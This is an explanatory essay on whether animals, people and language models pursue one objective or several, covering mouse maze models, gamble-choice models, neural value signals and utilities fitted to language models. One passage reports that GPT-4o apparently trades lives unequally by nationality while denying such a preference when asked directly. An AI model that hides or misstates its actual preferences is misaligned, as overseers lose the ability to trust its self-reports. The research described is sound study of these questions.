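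They used 238 stretches of 500 steps from the thirsty mice and fitted their models to 80% of the data. They tried two to five modes, and three worked best. They called these water, home and explore. In explore mode, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the port, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.4 for staying there. The higher reward for leaving makes sense because the port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds.

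Both kinds of history improved predictions on new data, and all the switching models beat a single reward. But the single reward depended only on the current location and action. Remembering the previous location improved the switching models, and remembering three or four locations improved them further, so memory would probably have helped the single reward too. The switching model was also far more flexible. The maze branches without loops, so its 127 locations allow 379 combinations of previous and current location, including staying in place. Three rewards have 1,137 usable values, and the switching probabilities add as many as 762 more. A single reward with one value for each location and action needs at most 508.

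A second dataset shows how weak a single-reward comparison model can be. It records mice wandering around an empty arena as sequences of nine common behaviours, such as walking, sniffing and grooming. Ke and colleagues report that their single-reward model scored −2.206 on held-out data. In natural logarithms, guessing uniformly among nine behaviours scores −2.197, so a reward of zero everywhere would have done slightly better. By their description, the model's reward could depend on both the current behaviour and the next one. Such a reward can reproduce how often each behaviour follows another if it equals the logarithm of each frequency. The low score therefore suggests a poor fit or an unstated restriction on the reward.

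On the same dataset, Ke and colleagues controlled better for switching itself by comparing their method with models that switch between patterns of behaviour but have no rewards. The models with rewards predicted better. This is evidence that rewards are a useful way to describe what a mouse does within a mode, but it doesn't show that one objective with enough memory would fail. Here, memory of the previous behaviour lowered the switching models' scores, perhaps because the researchers had merged repeated behaviours, which removed their timing.

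### How many rewards does a mouse need?

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, returned to the maze with a neural network that reads the mouse's history and decides how much weight to give each reward. They divided the 238 stretches into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Their scores rose with every reward they added:

| Number of rewards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
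|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.871 | −0.760 | −0.646 | −0.587 | −0.546 | −0.521 |

A model with one reward assigns the mouse's actual choice a probability of about 42%, compared with 52% for three rewards and 59% for six. The researchers report a figure of −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model, which corresponds to about 48%. The improvements from adding rewards are large, and they hold on data not used to train the models.

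The network does nothing when there is only one reward, so moving from one reward to several also adds a memory and about 50,000 parameters. These results therefore don't isolate what the extra objectives contribute. In one of Sheng and colleagues' comparisons, a different kind of network with three rewards scored only −0.871, the same as a single reward. Three rewards evidently don't help without a network that uses them at the right times. A better control would let a network with the same memory modify a single reward.

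The maze experiments may also leak the choice being predicted, because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. Suppose one reward favours turning left and another favours turning right. If the input shows that the mouse turned left, the network can put all its weight on the first reward and appear to predict the turn. More rewards would give it more ways to do this. A penalty on rapid switching limits the effect, but if the network sets the weights for the held-out score in the same way, the score partly reflects choices the network was given rather than choices it predicted.

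The table doesn't show how many rewards a mouse has, either. Six rewards scored best, but Sheng and colleagues focused on three because they were easy to interpret, adding more brought diminishing gains, and Ke and colleagues had used three. Sheng and colleagues warn that too many rewards divide behaviour into fragments that nobody can name. This is a reasonable way to choose a useful summary, but a mouse's brain need not be organised in the way researchers find easiest to name.

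### Several objectives or one changing body

Three switching rewards, r₁(s), r₂(s) and r₃(s), can also be written as a single reward r(s, *z*), where *z* is a hidden variable that stands for the current mode. Keramati and Gutkin's single drive works this way, with thirst as the hidden variable. An observer who couldn't measure thirst might conclude that a "water" objective had switched on and off.

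The hidden variable may even be outside the animal. A mouse that only ever wanted water would leave the port after drinking and come back when the port had refilled. None of the maze models includes the time since the last drink in its description of the situation, so the mouse's behaviour at the port would seem to change without any outside cause. A switching model would explain the change with a second reward.

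Switches between rewards can also mark stages of one task. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people controlling robot arms. With four rewards, it divided the movements into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. The held-out score rose from −2.52 with one reward to −0.82 with six. But someone moving a cup to a shelf has one aim throughout, and grasping the cup is a step towards it.

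Switching objectives can be tested against one objective that covers the whole trip by checking whether the animal plans beyond the next switch. In all three maze models, the mouse plans as though its current reward will last for ever. While it seeks water, it does not consider that it will later want to go home.

Suppose a thirsty mouse is three steps from each of two water ports. Home is two steps from one port and six from the other. Water and home each have a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A mouse that plans only for water values both ports at 0.9³ = 0.73 and has no preference. A mouse that expects to go home after drinking values the port nearer home at 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.32 and the other at 0.9³ + 0.9⁹ = 1.12, so it should choose the nearer one. If real mice did so consistently, the usual switching models would be wrong about how they plan. If they didn't, they might have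 separate objectives, or one planner that didn't look far enough ahead.

Methods exist for building the missing comparison model, which has a single reward that depends on history. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such a reward using a "reward machine", which has a small memory that changes when certain events occur. For the maze, one memory state could mean that the mouse had not yet drunk and another that it had. A planner with this reward would anticipate the change.

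A rival model based on Keramati and Gutkin's drive would need even fewer parameters, since researchers could estimate thirst from the times when each mouse drank. The comparisons by Ashwood, Ke and Sheng and their colleagues include neither kind of rival. Their studies show that a model needs more than a fixed map of rewards to predict the mice's behavior, but not whether it needs more than one objective. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) infers changing rewards from recurring patterns of movement, but it also leaves open what causes the changes.

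### Choosing between gambles

The single-objective rivals are much stronger in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, with the possible payoffs and their probabilities listed for each gamble. At the end, each participant received money according to one randomly selected gamble. The models had to predict the proportion of people who would choose each gamble.

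Expected utility theory values a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ at Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, also allows people to distort probabilities, so the value becomes Σ u(xᵢ)π(pᵢ). For example, a person might treat a 1% chance as though it were 5%. Earlier researchers had proposed particular formulas for *u* and π, but Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to search for the best functions. This gave each theory a better chance of predicting people's choices than its traditional versions had.

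Their new model has two utility functions and two probability-weighting functions. One utility function treats gains and losses symmetrically, while the other gives losses extra weight. One weighting function leaves probabilities roughly as they are, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two further networks take both gambles as input and set the mix for each pair of functions. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips this calculation and uses a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble.

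Suppose a person is offered an even chance of winning £10 or losing £8, and refusing is worth zero. A utility function that weighs gains and losses equally gives the gamble a value of 5 − 4 = 1. One that doubles losses gives it a value of 5 − 8 = −3. If the model gives the second function a weight of *w* and the first a weight of 1 − *w*, the blended value is 1 − 4*w*, so the person is more likely to accept than refuse when *w* is below a quarter. The networks can produce a different *w* for a different pair of gambles.

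Peterson and colleagues fitted each model to about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others, repeating the process 50 times. They report how often the models picked the more popular gamble:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned functions | 82.33% |
| Blend of two utility and two weighting functions | 84.15% |
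| Neural network without a theory | 84.81% |

The blend gets about 18 more problems right per thousand than prospect theory, and 27 more than expected utility. The gain is modest, but it closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between prospect theory and the unrestricted network.

Flexibility explains some of the gain, because the blending networks let the value of a payoff depend on the competing gamble. To control for this, Peterson and colleagues tested a model with one utility function and one weighting function, each of which can change in any way with the details of both gambles. The blend is a special case of that model, but the blend predicted new choices better because it needed less data to learn. Blending two fixed functions therefore described how people's valuations change better than allowing unlimited variation did.

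Fitting two utility functions isn't the same as finding two objectives. Within each pair of gambles, the model blends them into one utility function, and it also uses one blended weighting function. Both utility functions measure the value of money and differ mainly in how they treat losses, so they resemble two ways of pursuing one goal more than they resemble hunger and thirst.

The main results also pool choices from many people. If half the population dislikes losses and half doesn't, no single utility function will match the overall proportions, even if each person has one. The team therefore adjusted the blend to individual participants. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice, was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. This improvement of about 8% suggests that differences between people don't fully explain the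 blend's advantage. But this comparison is less even than the one in the table, because the prospect theory model used a traditional formula while the blend started from shapes learned on everyone's choices.

The amount of data affects the result too. With datasets as small as those in earlier research, theories designed by people tended to predict choices better than those the networks learned, but the order reversed as the data grew. A model with several functions might therefore predict worse than a model with one in a small study and better in a large one, even if participants choose the same way in both.

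### Preferences that go round in a circle

Small errors of prediction don't rule out a utility function, but a reliable cycle of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, would. In 1969 Tversky reported cycles in some people's choices between simple gambles. He proposed that they compared the gambles on one feature, and used another when the difference on the first was too small to matter.

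Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning, but ignores differences of less than 10 percentage points and then goes by the prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | £50 |
| B | 37% | £45 |
| C | 44% | £40 |

This person chooses A over B and B over C because the chances in each pair are close, so the choice depends on the prizes. But the person chooses C over A because the chances of those two differ by 14 points. Two objectives and a fixed rule therefore produce a cycle.

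People do not always make the same choice when they face the same pair again, which makes intransitive preferences hard to identify. Tversky looked for cycles in what people chose more than half the time. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. A person whose majority choices form a cycle might have a consistent ranking at every moment but change rankings between choices.

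One person's changing rankings can then produce a cycle, just as different voters' rankings can in majority voting. Suppose a person is equally likely to rank three gambles, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA or CAB. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

This explanation has limits, so it can fail. Any ranking without ties agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However a person mixes rankings, the three probabilities must therefore satisfy

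1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

In the example the sum is exactly 2. Someone who followed Tversky's rule nine times out of ten would have a sum of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Only two-thirds of all possible combinations of the three probabilities meet the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that Tversky's data do not refute a mixture. In later attempts to repeat his experiment, few people's choices fitted his rule.

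So Tversky's two-feature rule has not clearly outperformed consistent rankings. But explaining the choices with consistent rankings may require one person to have several. A single permanent ranking with occasional mistakes can't produce the two-thirds cycle, because the option chosen most often in each pair would still be the higher-ranked one. A mixture of rankings can, though the rankings may reflect one chooser's passing moods rather than the preferences of separate subagents.

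In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a model to six replications of Tversky's gambling task. The model adds up differences between gambles feature by feature and can predict cycles or consistent rankings depending on its parameters, so they did not have to assume either one. The timing of choices could provide a further test. If a person's rankings last for several minutes, choices made close together should be consistent, and cycles should appear only when researchers combine sessions. If the person uses Tversky's rule, cycles should appear within a single session.

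## Value signals inside brains and language models

Someone who follows Tversky's rule compares two gambles one feature at a time, without giving either an overall value. Behaviour rarely shows whether a person chooses this way, so neuroscientists have looked for overall values in the brain. Other researchers have begun to look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

### The common-currency argument

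The argument that brains use a single scale of value is that an animal choosing between food and water must compare them, and it can compare such different things only by placing both on one scale. On this view, its brain computes a value for each on that scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains how this reasoning encouraged the search for such values. Economic models of choice assume a single scale, so one would expect to find abstract values somewhere in the nervous system.

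The premise about comparison holds for deliberate choices but not for everything an animal does. A rat that turns left out of habit may not be comparing anything. The premise about the scale is weaker. An animal can rank plans by water and use food only to break ties, or remember that it likes berries better than roots without storing how much better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support this premise, because it concerns preferences rather than the mechanism that produces them. The economist Milton Friedman compared decision makers to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry, whether or not he has.

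In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues more modestly that a common scale is by far the most efficient way to make such trade-offs. Suppose an animal deals with 100 goods. Storing a separate exchange rate for every pair would take 4,950 numbers, while a common scale takes 100. If one food stops being nourishing, the animal has to correct 99 exchange rates, or just one value if it uses a common scale. This is a good reason to look for a common scale in brains, but only evidence from brains can show that brains have one.

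### What scanners and electrodes have found

In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed the evidence for a common currency from brain imaging, which detects the changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany neural activity. According to Sripada's summary of the results, activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of the goods a person sees, including food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes. This activity also helps to predict what people choose. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a critical review, adds smells and natural scenes to the list and describes a study in which activity in part of the prefrontal region tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces.

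*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that activity in the same place does not establish a common scale. The smallest spot a scanner can distinguish contains many neurons, so it could hold separate "food" neurons and "money" neurons. Better evidence comes from two studies that used activity patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to predict values or preferences across different kinds of goods. But both used only rewards, and a bigger reward also attracts more attention, so the patterns could reflect either value or attention. Punishments can separate the two, because losing £100 attracts about as much attention as winning £100 but is much worse.

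*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes experiments in which monkeys chose between juices while researchers used electrodes to record single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Suppose a monkey values one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple, and it takes one drop of grape over two of apple. Some neurons respond to the value of the apple juice on offer, which is 2, measured in drops of apple, whichever juice the monkey takes. Others signal that it chose grape, and a third group signals the value of what it chose, which is 3. These are the inputs and outputs expected of a circuit that compares values. Electrical stimulation of the region can also bias or disrupt the monkeys' choices.

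Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, a neuroscientist who helped to identify these cells, argues in a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (2015) that economic decisions are probably based on subjective values, because neurons in these regions encode those values and damage there selectively disrupts the decisions.

Damaging or inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects on choice, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*. Other regions also contain value signals, and interfering with several of them changes decisions too. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switching off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals don't need the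 orbitofrontal cortex to choose between things whose value they have already experienced. They describe an alternative view in which the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict values among other things.

### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that brains can compute values but doubt that they usually do. They define "value" as a single number that measures an item's worth in itself, in units that apply to every kind of good. This number should not depend on what else is available.

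They argue that many choices don't require working out an overall value for each option. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can take the cheapest, or compare the flats on each feature and take the one that wins most often. When experimenters let people uncover information about several options, people tend to look at one feature of every option before moving to the next. Someone working out the overall value of each option would more naturally finish with one option before starting another.

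Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the neural evidence. In the study that first reported value-coding neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the response to an option depended on the alternative. When an animal preferred A to B and B to C, these neurons responded weakly to B if the alternative was A and strongly if it was C. If they simply encoded a fixed value for B, they would respond the same way both times. They might still encode a fixed value but rescale it to fit the range of available options, because their firing rates are limited. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to say that the neurons signal a relative preference, the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. Some other studies have found more stable responses.

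Neurons that seem to signal an option's value might instead signal which option it is. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis trained a program to recognise, from the activity of monkeys' neurons, which of four amounts of juice a picture stood for. The program did better than chance, but the neurons might represent the amounts as four different things, like four flavours. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which a monkey sees a new combination of two pictures, each worth 0.05 millilitres of juice, and researchers check whether its neurons respond as they do to one picture worth 0.10 millilitres. They knew of nobody who had done this. The test would also need to include different kinds of goods, because neurons that simply tracked the volume of juice would pass it.

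A more basic difficulty is that researchers infer value from choice, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value. For example, directing people's attention to an item can make them prefer it and change activity in their orbitofrontal cortex, even though attention should not change what the item is worth. The item's value to the person may really have changed, but if every change in preference counts as a change in value, no experiment can distinguish a neuron that signals value from one that signals preference.

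Their alternative is that brains learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. The actor in an actor-critic learner works this way. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may come to choose the third every time and store weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The weights can still correlate with values during learning, so *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* warns that such a correlation doesn't show that the brain computes the values explicitly.

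Hayden and Niv support this with an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. Later, when they had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two options in the winning pair yield 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the two in the losing pair yield −0.25 and −0.75. Anyone who had learned these values would choose 0.25 over −0.25. A person who had learned only which option to favour within each pair would choose −0.25. So would a person who had learned values relative to each pair's average, because the worse winner is 0.25 below its average and the better loser is 0.25 above. The result is therefore evidence against values on one fixed scale, but not against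 every kind of value.

### One signal and one objective

Sripada replies that learning an action directly still requires a common currency, even if the brain does not use one when it chooses. After each attempt, the learner makes the action more or less likely according to the total reward that followed, which combines rewards from food, safety and everything else the learner seeks.

This is right about such learners, but it answers a different question. A system can have one objective without having a value for each option when it chooses, and it can have the values without the objective:

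| Design | One value for each option when choosing? | One objective that a learner pursues? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a combined drive for food and water | Yes | Yes |
| Actor trained on the same combined drive | No | Yes |
| Hunger and Thirst, with an arbitrator that adds their bids | Yes | No |
| Hunger and Thirst, each with a veto | No | No |

An electrode in the arbitrator would record a perfect common currency, even though Hunger learns only about food and Thirst only about water. The actor, by contrast, has a single objective and no such signal. The presence or absence of a value signal where the brain makes a choice therefore doesn't show how many objectives lie behind the choice.

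Sripada makes a similar argument about mental shortcuts. He concedes that people who use one don't compare their options by overall value. But they still have to choose a shortcut, and he cites a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which people learn how much each strategy is worth, given its accuracy and the time it takes. This model predicted people's strategies better than three simpler models did. Similarly, if two systems in the brain recommend different actions in formats that can't be compared, the brain can still compare how reliable the systems have been. These are plausible uses of a single scale, but a brain could compare strategies on one scale without having a scale for comparing food and water.

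The dispute also depends on what counts as a common currency. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Then a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, applies. In experiments of this kind, B keeps about half of the choices, while A and S share the rest. If each candidate had a fixed value, the formula used in inverse reinforcement learning would keep the odds between A and B the same after S applied.

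Sripada explains the result with a model in which attention moves between personality and work ethic. Each time attention turns to one of these, the candidates who are better on it gain value, until one candidate's total is high enough to be chosen. A and S split the gains when attention is on personality, while B gets all of the gains when it is on work ethic.

Each candidate has a running total on a common scale, so Sripada counts this as a common currency. But the total depends on who else has applied, so it isn't value as Hayden and Niv define it and can't serve as the fixed utility of decision theory. There is fairly good evidence that brains combine different goods at some stage, but much weaker evidence that they store a fixed value for each good and consult it by default.

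### Immediate and delayed rewards

A similar dispute concerns delayed rewards. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues argued that the brain has separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards. In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher argued instead that a single signal tracks a reward's subjective value, however long the delay.

The two views are hard to separate because immediate rewards usually have a higher subjective value. For someone who discounts hyperbolically, with *k* equal to 0.05 per day, $20 in thirty days is worth the same as $8 today. A region that followed subjective value would therefore respond much more to $20 today than to $20 next month, and might look like a system reserved for immediate rewards. A better test compares $20 today with $50 in thirty days, which this person values equally. A region that followed subjective value would respond equally to both, while a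 region that served only immediate rewards would respond only to the $20.

Kable and Glimcher's account is about the signal at the point of choice. Even if it is correct, that signal could be the sum of the values from a patient subsystem and an impatient one, since a sum of discounters can look like a single discounter.

More recent work has studied an earlier stage, the signals from which the brain learns what to expect. Short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, resemble the errors that drive temporal-difference learning. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that dopamine neurons differ in their discount factors.

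*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats became faster from the ventral striatum, through the dorsomedial, to the dorsolateral. Along this gradient, the signals fluctuated more quickly on their own, reflected past rewards over a shorter period, and discounted future rewards more steeply. The paper suggests that this range of timescales suits the range of things animals do, from singing a song, where less than a second matters, to hunting for hours.

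A discount factor can come from the wiring of a circuit. In temporal-difference learning, each prediction affects the error twice. It raises the error when it is new, multiplied by the discount factor γ, and lowers it at full size when it becomes the previous prediction. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports this pattern in dopamine neurons, which responded with a rise and a larger fall when researchers stimulated certain neurons in the striatum. The ratio of the rise to the fall sets γ. If the total rise were 9 and the total fall 10, for example, γ would be 0.9. Circuits with different ratios would have different time horizons.

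### Do many discount factors mean many objectives?

Subsystems that act to maximise rewards have different objectives if their discount factors differ, as the procrastinator's did. If they only make predictions, they can still share an objective despite having different discount factors, and one planner can use all their predictions, as Fedus and colleagues' learner did.

Suppose an animal's prediction with a discount factor γ of 0.5 has a value of 1.25. The animal can't tell from this whether to expect 10 units of food in three steps or 5 units in two. A second prediction with γ at 0.9 distinguishes the two cases, because its value would be 7.29 in the first and 4.05 in the second. An animal with one objective can therefore benefit from using many discount factors. It can work out how much food is coming and when, then apply whatever discounting its objective requires.

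Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model that comes closer to a collection of subagents. It contains many "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor, belief about the state of the world and estimates of the value of actions. Together they behave like one hyperbolic discounter, and the model's error signal matches dopamine recordings from standard conditioning experiments. Although the micro-agents discount delayed rewards differently and may hold different beliefs about the current state, they all learn about the same rewards, so they don't have separate goals such as getting food or getting water.

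The results from rats are compatible with one objective or several. An animal could have several objectives with different time horizons if each part of the striatum used its own predictions to control behaviour, or just one if a later stage combined the predictions. To tell these apart, an experimenter could alter the dopamine signal in one part of the striatum and see whether the animal merely misjudges delays or starts to pursue nearer rewards over distant ones that it still predicts correctly.

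### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can read every internal activation of an open language model and ask it thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did both to test whether language models have coherent preferences. They drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

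They fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the language model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model prefers the first about 84% of the time.

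The random-utility model has to predict choices between 124,750 pairs of outcomes using only 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on comparisons they had not used for fitting, and found that it was more accurate for larger language models. Larger models also made firmer choices and had fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of trios of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

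Other tests checked for more than a consistent ranking. As models became more capable, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The value models placed on means also reflected the ends they led to. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting points and two possible endings, and a starting point might have a 70% or 20% chance of leading to the good ending. In more capable models, the utility of a starting point more closely matched where it led. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion.

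The researchers then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to predict the average utility and variance of an outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. The activations therefore contain information about how a model will rank an outcome.

The model may not use that information, and the same uncertainty applies to neurons. A probe might detect how pleasant an outcome sounds, which would correlate with the model's preferences without causing them. Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences by retraining it to agree with a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement from 73.2% to 90.6%. A more direct test would push the activations along the direction the probe had found, without retraining the model, and check whether its choices changed as predicted.

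Even if a probe passed this test, that would show only that the model contains a value signal, not that the signal is an objective. A model could evaluate human lives, money and its own interests separately, then combine them with fixed weights, and its choices would still be transitive. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities grow more alike as the models become more capable, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Models could come to share a ranking by learning how people usually rank things.

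Some evidence suggests that the ranking guides what models do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But the match was far from perfect, and naming a painting is only answering a question. An objective should also influence behavior in long tasks where nobody asks the model what it prefers.

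### How stable are the utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for sensitivity to wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the questions after long passages about software bugs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these variations.

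Two sets of utilities can be strongly correlated and still rank many pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. If both sets are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.9, for example, they disagree on about one pair in seven. Most of these reversals involve outcomes with similar utilities, while outcomes that are far apart, like an asteroid strike and a free kayak, keep the correlation high. The software passages are also a mild test, because they have nothing to do with the choice. A conversation that argued for one of the options would be a harder test.

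Changing the role a model plays has a much larger effect. To map political views, the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Changing one line of its instructions can therefore make the same network produce a very different utility function. Utilities fitted without such a line may describe the model's default character better than they describe the network as a whole.

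Forced choices also hide the difference between indifference and incomplete preferences. When it had no firm preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this habit as a way to express indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. But Wentworth's pizza committee might also answer "A" whenever it had to choose between its two toppings. Adding a small bonus to one option, like the pennies in his example, would distinguish the two cases. A model that is indifferent between a horse and a kayak should prefer the kayak plus $10 to the horse, while a model that doesn't rank them may not.

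To calculate exchange rates between lives, the study's researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of people in each country. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Hayden and Niv describe a similar problem in people, whose values differ according to how researchers measure them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct many preferences when asked for them, instead of reading them off an internal scale. A language model's answers could likewise be orderly within one kind of question without coming from a scale that it uses for others.

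When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 at once and another sum after 1 to 60 months, it discounted the delayed money along a curve very close to a hyperbola. As with people, one discounting process or several could produce such a curve, so even an excellent fit doesn't show how many objectives the model has. The researchers left out of the main analysis any models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

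### Disagreement in a chain of thought

The models tested in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer with a single letter. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and often raise objections to their own ideas as they do. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these models reason well partly because they simulate a discussion between different perspectives, and cites Minsky's society of mind as a forerunner.

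They compared chains of thought from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with those from similar models without this training, using 8,262 problems. Another language model judged what each text contained. After controlling for length and the problem, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. QwQ-32B was 29 points more likely than its counterpart to set conflicting views against each other.

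The judge also divided each text among imagined speakers. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge found seven speakers. One proposed lively alternatives, and another objected that the word "deep-seated", added in one proposal, had no basis in the original.

To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true numbers, and with two speakers it attributed 82% of the words correctly. This shows that the judge can tell different people apart, but not how it would treat one person thinking aloud, who may also say "but wait" and change direction. Testing it on a single speaker would be more useful, because a chain of thought has only one writer.

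The team's intervention is stronger evidence that the style matters. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they identified an activation pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. When they strengthened this pattern while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, which required combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the pattern the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less, but still raised accuracy about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one.

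The model also checked its work and backtracked more often when the pattern was stronger. Kim and colleagues estimate that a little over a fifth of the gain came through strategies like these. The rest may come from having several perspectives, or from other effects of interrupting a line of thought that isn't working, which would also help a single planner that stopped to reconsider.

None of this gives the imagined speakers objectives of their own. The speaker who proposed "deep-seated" was trying to follow the user's instructions, and the one who rejected it was enforcing them. They disagreed about how to do the task, and the model still produced one answer.

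Another of the team's experiments is evidence for a single objective. They trained small language models with a reward that depended only on giving correct answers in the right format, and the models still began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models that had first learned to write in a conversational style also improved faster than those that had learned to write monologues, especially early in training. The disagreements served one overall purpose, as the conflicts between Livnat and Pippenger's agents did, but here no part of the system had a separate reward. A speaker with its own objective would sometimes argue for it even when that led to a wrong answer, and training that rewards only right answers would tend to remove that habit.
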